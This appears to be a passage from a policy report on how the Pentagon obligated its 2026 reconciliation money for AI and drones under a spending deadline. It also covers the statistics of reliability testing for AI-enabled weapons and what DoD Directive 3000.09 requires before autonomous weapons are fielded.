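Offices also got the money late. An agency can't commit funds until the White House budget office releases them, and Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in April that the budget office had not done so until March. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said in March that all but $1.3 billion had gone to the services and program managers, according to Defense One's *Record-smashing $1.5-trillion spending proposal will fund only the ‘most essential things’* (2026). Many offices so had about seven months to commit money that Congress had made available over five fiscal years. The plan had scheduled many awards for January through March, so some of them were probably already late when the money arrived.

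On April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that $26 billion was on contract. Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation ‘floodgates’ about to open after slow start for contracts, Hegseth says* quotes him as saying "we've got the floodgates about to open". At a July 14 hearing, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that $67.5 billion had been obligated by early July (*To Consider the Nominations of*, 2026). A week later, several Democratic senators said that more than $75 billion of the $156 billion was still unspent.

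The pace of commitments then rose sharply. On September 30 a Senate aide told Roll Call that the Pentagon had committed about 90 percent of the $156 billion, which implied about $60 billion in commitments since late July. Two days later Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a Breaking Defense count of $142 billion. On October 28 Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026) carried the Pentagon's October release, which raised the figure to $148.5 billion out of $152.4 billion. The release describes the number as an early estimate from internal records, with final data due by the end of the year.

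On these figures, the Pentagon obligated an average of about $1.3 billion a week in the year to early July, then more than $6 billion a week until the end of September, roughly a fivefold increase. Liebman and Mahoney found a similar 4.9-fold jump in ordinary federal contract spending, but it lasted one week rather than nearly three months.

The $148.5 billion includes money that did not go into contracts, such as about $2.6 billion that paid for the $1,776 bonuses for service members that President Trump announced in December 2025. The April figure of $26 billion includes only money on contract, so subtracting it from the October total would exaggerate the surge.

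### The price of waiting

An office that held a dollar past October 1 kept 91.7 cents of it. Waiting therefore made sense only if it would raise the value bought with each remaining dollar by more than about 9 percent (1 ÷ 0.917 = 1.09). If the government makes the same cut again in October 2027, an office that holds a dollar past both dates will keep 84 cents, and the required increase will be about 19 percent.

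A good test should be able to improve the value of a purchase by 9 percent. A drone office with $100 million might have to choose between signing in September and waiting until spring for the results of a flight test. Suppose the drone has a probability p of being worthless, and the test would reveal this and let the office buy a working drone at the same price instead. Signing in September has an expected value of (1 − p) × $100 million. Waiting is worth $91.7 million whether or not the first drone works. The office should wait if p is above 8.3 percent, and the risk of serious failure in a new AI system could easily be higher than that.

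The example leaves out the harm to troops if a good drone arrives six months later. It also assumes the office must commit everything at once. An office could instead buy a small first batch and hold contract options on the rest until tests are done, but the money for those options would stay unobligated and still be subject to the cut.

The loss looked larger across the whole department. If all of the $126 billion left in late April had remained on October 1, the department would have lost about $10.5 billion to the cut. Under the earlier White House schedule, which left somewhat under $40 billion for later years, it would have lost about $3 billion.

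Officials also had political reasons to hurry. At the July hearing on Hurst's nomination as permanent comptroller, Reed asked whether the department intended to obligate the remainder before September 30. The administration was also asking Congress for another $350 billion through the same procedure, and a large unspent balance would have been awkward. After the year closed, Hurst praised a "record-high execution rate". This does not prove that officials cared more about the spending rate than about the 8.3 percent cut, but the size of the cut alone does not easily explain why they committed so much.

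### The AI, autonomy and drone money

The Department of War's plan divides the money into 261 lines. The table below lists the main ones for AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems. The dates are forecasts from the plan, not records of when officials signed.

| What the line pays for | Amount | Planned award |
|---|---|---|
| Medium uncrewed surface vessels | $2.1 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Small uncrewed surface vessels | $1.53 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
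| Industrial base for small drones | $1.4 billion | Details classified |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicles | $1.3 billion | From fiscal 2026 |
| Industrial base for one-way attack drones | $1 billion | Not given |
| Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $678 million | Details classified |
| Cheap, expendable autonomous systems | $500 million | Not given |
| AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding | $450 million | Not given |
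| Marine Corps uncrewed combat aircraft | $270 million | Not given |
| Wave-powered underwater vehicles | $250 million | Not given |
| GenAI.mil and trials of AI agents | $250 million | Not given |
| Cyber Command AI | $250 million | Details classified |
| Automation and AI for financial audits | $200 million | Not given |
| Autonomous underwater munitions | $200 million | Not given |
| Maritime autonomy development and testing | $188 million | April to September 2026 |
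| AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | $145 million | Not given |
| MQ-25 carrier-based refueling drone | $100 million | March 2026 |
| Robotic ground combat vehicles | $92.5 million | January to March 2026 (Army share) |
| One-way attack drones with advanced autonomy | $50 million | Details classified |

These lines total almost $11 billion, about 7 percent of the Pentagon's reconciliation money. The true share for AI is probably higher, because the table leaves out $1.3 billion for defenses against drones and a classified $2 billion line for scaling up commercial technology. But some of the money in the table pays for hulls, engines and factories that have nothing to do with AI.

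Two of the lines, worth $1.5 billion together, belong to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in August 2025 to speed the development and fielding of uncrewed systems. Its $500 million line is for "preventing delays" in delivering expendable autonomous systems. The group is therefore under pressure to field systems by a certain date as well as to obligate the money by a deadline, so it would be hard to blame any shortcut in its purchases on the cut alone.

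### Contracts, competition and tests

Few entries in the plan state a contract type, but the naval entries give some details. Most of the medium-vessel money, $2.05 billion, was for 10 to 20 vessels from several companies. It also covered operational testing of the first version and prototypes of the next one under other transaction agreements. For extra-large underwater drones, the Navy planned awards to at least two companies through a process in which firms offer commercial products to solve a stated problem. Both purchases therefore included some competition, which counts against the idea that a rushed office gives the money to one familiar supplier.

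Part of the money for small surface vessels pays contractors to own and operate the boats, which the plan presents as a way to field them faster. This arrangement could let the Navy drop a disappointing boat without having bought it. It could also leave the performance data with the contractor unless the contract gives the Navy access, and the plan does not specify the data terms.

Development and buying can overlap, as with the autonomous underwater munition. The plan provides $80 million to finish developing a cheaper commercial torpedo and $120 million to buy 240 of them at $500,000 each. If officials committed both sums before October 1, they ordered the torpedoes while engineers were still finishing the design. The plan does not describe the contracts, so it is unclear whether officials did this or whether they could cancel the order after a bad test.

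The plan also includes undefinitized contract actions, which let work start before the price is settled. The Navy intended to use one worth $113.1 million, within 90 to 120 days of receiving the money, to improve the engine housings of V-22 aircraft. This was not an AI purchase, and the plan's AI lines do not mention such contracts. Public contract records will eventually show whether offices used them for drones in September.

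Congress also paid for testing, through three lines that go to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office responsible for test ranges and facilities:

- A proving ground for robotic and autonomous systems gets $174 million, spread over fiscal 2026 and 2027. More than half goes to portable instruments, software for evaluating autonomy and support for the tests. Another $54.5 million pays for a mock enemy force that can fight autonomous systems in large numbers.
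- AI testing gets $124 million. The largest part measures how well AI works on equipment in the field during joint command-and-control experiments. Another part pays for software to find out what causes an AI system to perform well or badly.
- A digital test environment gets $250 million, mainly for shared cloud computing and for software to plan and run tests.

Together they come to $548 million, about 5 percent of the total in the table above. The full test budget is larger, because several of the purchase lines include tests without giving a separate amount for them. New test money on this scale suggests that the fund did not simply give up testing for speed. But ranges and software take time to build, and if the Pentagon obligated money for the drones and the proving ground in the same months, the first drones may arrive before the proving ground is ready.

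### How risky the rush was

In June 2026, most of the money was still uncommitted. Program offices were straining to get it under contract by October 1 while also securing fair prices and enough oversight, an unnamed defense official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon races to spend $152B reconciliation pot* (2026). A senior official defended the department's approach as "timely, yet responsible".

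Elaine McCusker, a former acting Pentagon comptroller now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was less worried. She thought the risk should be minimal if the money went to programs with mature requirements and to long-standing funding gaps. Much of the fund fits that description. The plan puts $5.4 billion into two destroyers under an existing multiyear contract, $4.6 billion into a submarine from a class already in production and $3.15 billion into the F-15EX fighter. An office can add money to purchases like these quickly because it has already decided what to buy.

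The AI lines fit McCusker's condition less well than the MQ-25, which has a defined design and a planned first production lot. The $145 million line for AI in attack drones and naval systems describes work on radios and combat systems for small boats, then adds that officials will "explore options for new and advancing technologies". The $127 million line for trials of AI agents covers unspecified combat and office tasks. This spending may turn out well, since trials are a reasonable way to learn what to buy. But McCusker's reassurance does not extend to it, because the requirements are not mature.

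She also said that the slow release of the money, workforce reductions, the choice of acquisition strategies and the late base budget had "challenged the system." The late budget mattered because the same contracting offices were also working through roughly $860 billion in regular appropriations, which had arrived in February. A Senate source told Roll Call that in the final week of September the Pentagon also rushed to commit about $93 million left from a fund for arming Ukraine. The overlapping work resembles the workload problem that Liebman and Mahoney suggested as a cause of poor year-end contracts, except that it went on for months.

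The obligation totals measure only how much money officials committed, so they cannot show who was right. Judging the quality of the spending would require evidence of what officials bought, on what terms, and how it performed. Contract records should eventually show the number of bidders and the type of pricing. Evidence on performance will take longer, since operational testers need working systems and trained users. Secrecy will also limit the evidence, because about $2.4 billion of the AI and drone money in the table is in budget lines whose details are classified.

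Even with good records, a fair comparison will be difficult. Comparing drones that the Pentagon bought in April with similar ones it bought in September could mislead, because offices tend to sign their easiest deals first. The September contracts might look worse even if the deadline did no harm. A better comparison might use money that officials chose to hold back.

### Money that officials did not rush

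The Navy and Air Force each obligated 99.2 percent of their share, and the Army 98.1 percent. The Pentagon's other offices had the largest share, $58.1 billion, and obligated 94.9 percent of it. They accounted for about $2.9 billion of the roughly $3.9 billion left unobligated.

Some of this was deliberate. Hurst said that, after talking with Congress, the department had reserved money for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in important supply chains; the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology; and the Economic Defense Unit. According to the release that Newsroom America carried, the department wanted to keep investment options open into fiscal 2027 and get the most from the money. If the cut applied to the full $3.9 billion, it came to about $320 million.

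Officials thus accepted a possible loss in exchange for more time, much as recommended in the reserve model. The release does not specify the amount for each office or whether any AI project was involved. The Defense Innovation Unit handles some of the uncrewed boats and underwater drones in the plan, so AI purchases could have benefited. The decision also shows that waiting was possible, at least for offices whose leaders had cleared it with Congress.

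The Pentagon tried another way to avoid a rushed purchase with $1.2 billion for Iron Beam, an Israeli laser defense system. That money was separate from the reconciliation funds, and officials could not obligate it after September 30, 2026. In proposals published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, the department said talks with Israel might run past the deadline and asked Congress to cancel the money and provide it again to give officials more time. An office with an untested AI system could make the same kind of request, but it would need an act of Congress each time.

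### The request for another $50 billion

On October 14, 2026, two weeks after the deadline, Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion more in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. He called it a one-time investment and described an increase from hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year to millions in later years, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. By comparison, the table above lists less than $11 billion for all AI and uncrewed systems.

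Oliverio reports the $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion in the fiscal 2027 budget request for the Drone Dominance program. That program includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defend against them and $4.5 billion for autonomous systems that work together. The budget documents do not show that the $50 billion and the $53.6 billion are the same money, or that the $50 billion is only for buying drones.

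Congress had not approved the additional reconciliation money by late October. The administration had requested $350 billion in all, nearly a quarter of its $1.5 trillion defense budget for fiscal 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, as CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* explains. Wicker had hoped the bill would pass in November, while Reed called the outlook "very dubious". Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, advised Air Force leaders to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request, where funding would be more stable.

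The uncertainty also affects the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants to create, which would both buy drones and use them in operations. Congress will have a say in the plan. The command's start-up money depends on the same doubtful bill, Myers (2026) reported on October 25 in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. If Congress does pass the bill and the 1985 law applies to it in the same way, drone offices could again have only a few months to use the full amount, even though the money would legally remain available for several years.

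## How much testing an AI system needs, and what a shorter schedule gives up

A drone office with only a few months to commit its money may also have only a few weeks for tests. The number of tests a system needs depends on how rare failures must be and how sure officials want to be of that before troops rely on it, not on the budget calendar. An office with fewer test days can still field the system on time if it accepts a weaker claim about how often the system will fail. Standard statistics can measure how much weaker that claim is. This calculation helps assess how a deadline could lead to harm by reducing testing, and how much the official who approves fielding can know. It cannot establish whether spending deadlines actually shorten tests.

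### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and no result influences the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, start from the same formula. To show that the failure rate is below some limit p₀, testers ask how likely a clean record would be if the system only just missed the limit. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

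(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀).

For a limit of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials, matching Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it gives 2,995 trials. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same results.

The formula can also be solved for the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, testers can claim only that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 2 percent for 150 trials and about 9.5 percent for 30.

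The 95 percent means that a system failing at least 1 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. It is not the chance that the system is good enough. A bad system is much more likely to pass a shorter test. One that fails 5 percent of the time has a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, and almost no chance of getting through 299.

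All these figures assume that the system never fails during testing. If it fails once, testers need 473 trials in total to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 percent, and if it fails twice they need 628. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A program that schedules exactly 299 trials will therefore probably need more, unless its system is far better than required.

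### From trials to days on the range

A hypothetical drone carries an image classifier that must tell missile launchers from farm trucks. In each trial, a crew arranges and camouflages some vehicles, the drone approaches from a new direction, and testers record whether the classifier labels the vehicles correctly. Moving the vehicles takes time, so the team manages five trials a day.

| Trials without a failure | Claim supported at 95% confidence | Days on the range |
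|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fails less than about 9.5% of the time | 6 |
| 150 | Less than about 2% | 30 |
| 299 | Less than 1% | 60 |
| 2,995 | Less than 0.1% | 599 |

If the program cuts testing from 60 days to 30, the failure rate that testers cannot rule out roughly doubles. Over 200 missions, they would have to allow for an average of four failures instead of two. If the program cuts testing to six days, they would have to allow for an average of 19. The drone may be just as good in each case, but the official who approves it has less evidence of that when testing is shorter.

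Whether a shorter schedule matters depends on what the system does. Six days of testing may be plenty for a tool that sorts photographs for analysts who will check every one. A weapon that selects its own targets may need a stronger assurance than "below 1 percent."

Testing can't support some claims about failure rates even when the schedule isn't rushed. At five days a week, 599 range days take more than two years, not counting delays for storms or repairs. The software pathway gives a program one year to deliver its first product. If the drone team tested on every working day of that year, it could complete about 1,250 trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.24 percent if none failed. More time would help, but it still wouldn't be enough to support the claims needed for systems that must almost never fail.

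### Independent trials from the conditions of use

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet on a test range.

A drone's camera might capture 1,000 frames of a truck in one approach. Because the truck and the light are the same throughout, the classifier will tend to get the frames all right or all wrong. If ρ is the correlation between frames, m frames contain about as much information on the error rate as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about ten independent ones, but a hurried team could be tempted to count them as 1,000 trials.

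Separate runs can be related too. Salako and Zhao give several reasons why software failures cluster. The system may stay in conditions it handles badly, an early error may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more stressful. Ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims, according to Salako (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Salako and Zhao also found that a record with some failures can occasionally justify more confidence than a record with none. A system with no recorded failures may still be one that fails in clusters, if the first cluster has not yet occurred, while a few isolated failures make clustering less likely.

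*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an example to show why tests need realistic conditions. Suppose a classifier recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94 percent accuracy, while a colleague who reverses the numbers measures 86 percent. Neither tester has made a mistake, but Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there should expect 90.7 percent.

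Both testers could correct their results, because they know the ratio of dogs to cats. Military testers rarely know what share of the vehicles in a future war will be decoys, and an enemy who learns which decoys fool the drone will build more of them. A failure rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the test conditions, as in "below 1 percent in open desert, by day, without decoys". If the schedule leaves no time for night trials, the team can honestly report a failure rate only for daytime, however many trials it completed.

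### The Pentagon's manuals

The National Academies study *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons, according to Federal News Network. The Air Force's test system was designed for physical weapons. The study also treated the problem as one that other federal agencies shared. Blatt's news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), listed testing among the areas that needed immediate and sustained investment.

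The Pentagon has since issued two main documents. DOT&E's December 2024 manual governs operational testing. The department, publishing as the Department of War (DoW), still listed the manual in July 2026 with its original date and no recorded changes. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, showed no replacement for the guidebook. DoD later added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025).

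Manuals set out what testers have to do, while guidebooks give detailed advice on how to do it, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The Department of Defense says the developmental testing office has no formally approved AI policy yet and refers testers to the guidebook in the meantime. A program that skips the guidebook's advice for lack of time may therefore not be breaking any rule.

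Even the binding manual allows a shorter test. In it, the Department of Defense tells operational test agencies to define adequate testing for themselves, for example by measuring how varied the test data are and how closely they match the place where the system will be used. In practice, whether the drone gets 30 trials or 299 depends on its program's test plan, and a program manager with a fielding date to meet can argue for the smaller number.

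### What makes AI harder to test

Six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, four times of day and five kinds of decoy make 600 combinations of test conditions. The drone team would need 120 range days to try each combination once, and would still know almost nothing about how often the drone fails in any one of them.

Testers of ordinary weapons get around this by interpolating. If a missile flies well at 5,000 feet and at 10,000 feet, they have good reason to expect it to fly well at 7,500. They also know where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. The DoD guidebook explains that most machine learning models have no comparable theory behind them. Unacceptable results can be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of at its edges, and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. Testers may not even be able to repeat a failure, because they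 cannot recreate the exact image that caused it. The guidebook therefore advises them to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

A second difficulty is that the battlefield will differ from the test data. A classifier trained on summer photographs may have to work in snow for the first time in combat, or an enemy may exploit its weaknesses. The Department of Defense requires testers to include examples unlike the training data. They must also try attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which tricks the finished model. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but testers can't try attacks they haven't thought of.

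Updates make old results partly obsolete. If the drone's developer replaced the classifier every month and testers treated each version as new, they would have time for about 105 trials per version. However many years they tested, the most they could ever claim is that the failure rate was below about 2.8 percent. Treating each version as new is too pessimistic, because much of the old behavior usually survives an update, but it is hard to know how much without testing again. The manual requires programs to plan for this retesting, and autonomous weapons are subject to further rules.

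A system's failure rate also depends on the people who use it. Suppose the classifier is wrong 1 percent of the time and operators catch nine of every ten errors. One decision in 1,000 then goes wrong. If months of good results make the operators complacent and they catch only half the errors, the figure rises to five in 1,000, though the software has not changed. Too little trust is also a problem. In an example from the DoD guidebook, a chemical attack detector trained mainly to avoid missing an attack gives so many false alarms that it becomes unusable. The think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a system may not reflect how it performs in operations. Testers therefore need trials with ordinary users, and training and scheduling those users takes longer than running tests on a computer.

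General-purpose models are even harder to test, because nobody can list everything users will ask of them. In early 2025 the DoD guidebook described testing for generative AI as "still in its infancy", and the manual's procedures do not apply to generative AI. The Pentagon has gone ahead with such systems anyway. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools) to scan intelligence and present commanders with options.

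The announcement promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current methods could support such a promise. It reviewed 240 documented test practices, found eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. For example, testers save time by sorting cases into groups and trying one from each, which assumes that the others in the group will turn out the same way. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes two unit transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might check the harmless one and assume the other is fine.

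An agent that remembers past work can also change without an update, so its test results can become outdated while its version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole agent system. As methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined set of missions or that its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Richard and colleagues reasoned mostly from published methods and ran no experiments, and classified programs may have better methods than the published ones.

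### Getting the evidence sooner

A computer can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but the law does not accept simulation alone as an operational test. Some simulation methods find rare failures faster than random trials do. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, describes one called subset simulation. The computer runs a batch of random scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, generates variations on them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, four rounds lead to events with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Engineers in the review said the method works poorly when scenarios have very many variables, as battlefield scenarios do.

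The bigger limit is that a simulator may be wrong. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found no rigorous way to translate a simulator's realism into a measurable level of risk. Testers can repeat some simulated trials on the range and compare the results, but the same arithmetic limits what they can conclude. If the simulator correctly predicts all 30 live trials, testers can claim only that it is wrong less than about 9.5 percent of the time.

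**Designed experiments.** Testers can learn more from each trial by planning the set carefully. If they care about six conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and decoys or no decoys, they need 64 trials to try every combination. Six well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings from different conditions at least once. The drone team could finish those six in two days, instead of the 13 needed for all 64.

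The six trials might still miss a failure that occurs only at night, in rain and with decoys. The DoD guidebook says that designed experiments tend to make machine learning systems look more predictable than they are, because the analysis assumes smooth behavior between the tested points. Testers also cannot calculate a failure rate from these experiments without further information, because they choose the combinations for coverage rather than by how often they occur. Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial testing of AI for this reason, while the DoD manual lists it among the methods testers should use. Both positions make sense if testers use combinatorial testing to find faults and do not report the share of trials failed as the failure rate in combat.

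Testers can also use each result to choose a harder next trial. This finds weaknesses quickly but gives little information about how often they would cause failures in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing such faults barely improves reliability in civilian use, but it may be worth more in war, because an enemy who finds one can trigger it repeatedly.

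Sequential testing, which means checking the results after every trial, saves the most time with bad systems. A drone that fails one trial in ten will, on average, fail for the first time on its second day at the range, and the program can then send it back for repairs. Sequential testing saves no time with a good system, because under any stopping rule, testers need at least 299 successful trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, unless they bring in other evidence.

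Testers also can't keep checking an ordinary statistical result and stop when it looks favorable, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to calculate ranges for the failure rate that remain valid whenever testing stops. That would suit a military project whose funding or time at a test site could end abruptly. But the method partly relies on tracing the paths through a program's code, which would probably be difficult with a large neural network.

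**Bayesian methods** combine test results with earlier evidence, such as laboratory tests or the record of a similar system. Without useful earlier evidence, they barely reduce the number of trials needed. If testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, as in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), they need 298 trials without a failure instead of 299.

The savings come from stronger initial beliefs. In the cautious approach that Salako and Zhao build on, an assessor states only a partial belief, for example a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The method then assumes the worst about everything left unstated. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the required limit b is at least

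θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With a target of 0.1 percent and a limit of 1 percent, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident in the target needs 83 clean trials to reach 95 percent confidence in the limit. One who starts out 50 percent confident needs 326, which is more than they would need without the method. The drone team would need 17 days in the first case and 66 in the second. If strong laboratory evidence justifies the 90 percent, the weeks saved are legitimate. But an office with a deadline has a reason to be optimistic, so testers should record the starting belief and the evidence for it before the trials begin.

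Testers can use the developer's earlier evidence only if the contract gives them access to it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from AI research do not suit the Pentagon, because one organization develops the system and another tests it.

Automated regression tests can rerun thousands of stored cases in minutes after each update. The Department of Defense manual instructs testers to automate as much as possible. These tests would show whether the drone's new classifier could no longer recognize a truck in fog.

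A new version of a model can score well on average and still make new errors. Two versions might both label 98 percent of the stored images correctly, while only the newer one mistakes ambulances for launchers. The DoD guidebook therefore says these tests should also cover the worst cases. Stored images also don't include decoys that the enemy invented last month, and developers who see the same cases repeatedly may tune the model to them.

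Statisticians have begun to work out when test results from an old version of a system can count toward a new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews this research, which depends on assumptions about the update, such as that it improved the software. That assumption may be reasonable for a small repair and much less reasonable for a retrained model.

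**Data from use.** Units in the field can gather far more experience than a test team, and under real conditions, but their records have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In one of their examples, the software makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two of each kind. If the log shows only that four errors occurred, an assessor has to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such incomplete data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

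Judging a system's decisions also requires knowing what the right ones would have been. When a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. If a drone overlooks a camouflaged launcher, its operators may never find out, and a vehicle it strikes may be too badly damaged to identify. Experience from use also comes too late to inform the decision to field the system, and troops and civilians bear the risk while that experience accumulates.

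## What Pentagon policy requires before an autonomous weapon is fielded

Weapons that can choose their own targets must satisfy the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) as well as the ordinary test rules. The directive, which replaced a 2012 version, requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top officials before development and again before fielding. These rules govern testing and fielding, two of the steps through which a spending deadline could lead to harm, but only audits can show whether officials follow them.

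### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it. Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that doesn't need an operator's permission to fire still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model would be too broad. The weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and steer itself to impact, provided a person chooses what to attack.

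A drone with an image classifier could belong in either category. It is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out one missile launcher on a screen and the drone homes in on it, and autonomous if the operator sends it to patrol a valley and attack any launcher it recognizes.

Neither definition mentions AI. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle for up to nine hours until it detects an enemy radar, then attack it with no human involved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained in 2022 that ordinary software can do this without AI.

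Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

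Military officers have sometimes thought the policy was stricter than it is. In 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that a human had to authorize each engagement at some point. CSIS replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule, and that the policy expressly exempted some counter-drone weapons from senior review. Misreadings like this can delay useful systems without improving safety.

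The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is reasonable as policy but awkward for testers, who need something to measure. The directive is more concrete about controls. Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Testers can check all of this with ordinary users.

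### Testing and retesting

The directive's testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee the program. They are broader than the legal production gate, which covers only major programs. The same basic requirements apply to a small armed drone bought through the middle tier as to a fighter jet.

Every weapon within the directive's scope must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, as well as verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and should show that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from its operator.

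Testers must look for behavior that nobody anticipated. For systems with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. A weapon that performs well but takes months to correct could therefore fail the directive's standard.

The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. Before development, senior reviewers check that the planned testing fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Depending on who decides, either 30 or 299 trials without a failure could pass as "sufficient confidence", although 30 support a much weaker claim about the failure rate. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so numerical limits may exist elsewhere.

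A program manager short of range time can thus argue for fewer trials without breaking the directive. DOT&E must approve the operational test plan only for major programs and others on its oversight list. For a smaller weapon that needs no senior review, the service that wants the weapon largely decides how much testing is enough.

Further rules apply to changes made after initial operational testing, because an update can make earlier results obsolete. Engineers must test changed software to confirm that critical safety features still work. DOT&E can also require extra tests of each new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

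These rules are better suited to conventional software than to machine learning. If an update lets the drone go from tracking to attacking without waiting for its operator, the change in its states is obvious. But if the developer retrains the image classifier, the drone may have the same states as before and start mistaking ambulances for launchers. The directive requires "appropriate" testing in this case too, but engineers have no obvious signal that they need a large test. The services, DOT&E and the under secretary for research and engineering are supposed to monitor for such changes, and DOT&E has had fewer people to do this since the 2025 staff cuts.

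### Senior review

Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they belong to an exempt category. The main requirements become stricter between the two approvals:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
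| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that it is possible |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct the system quickly |
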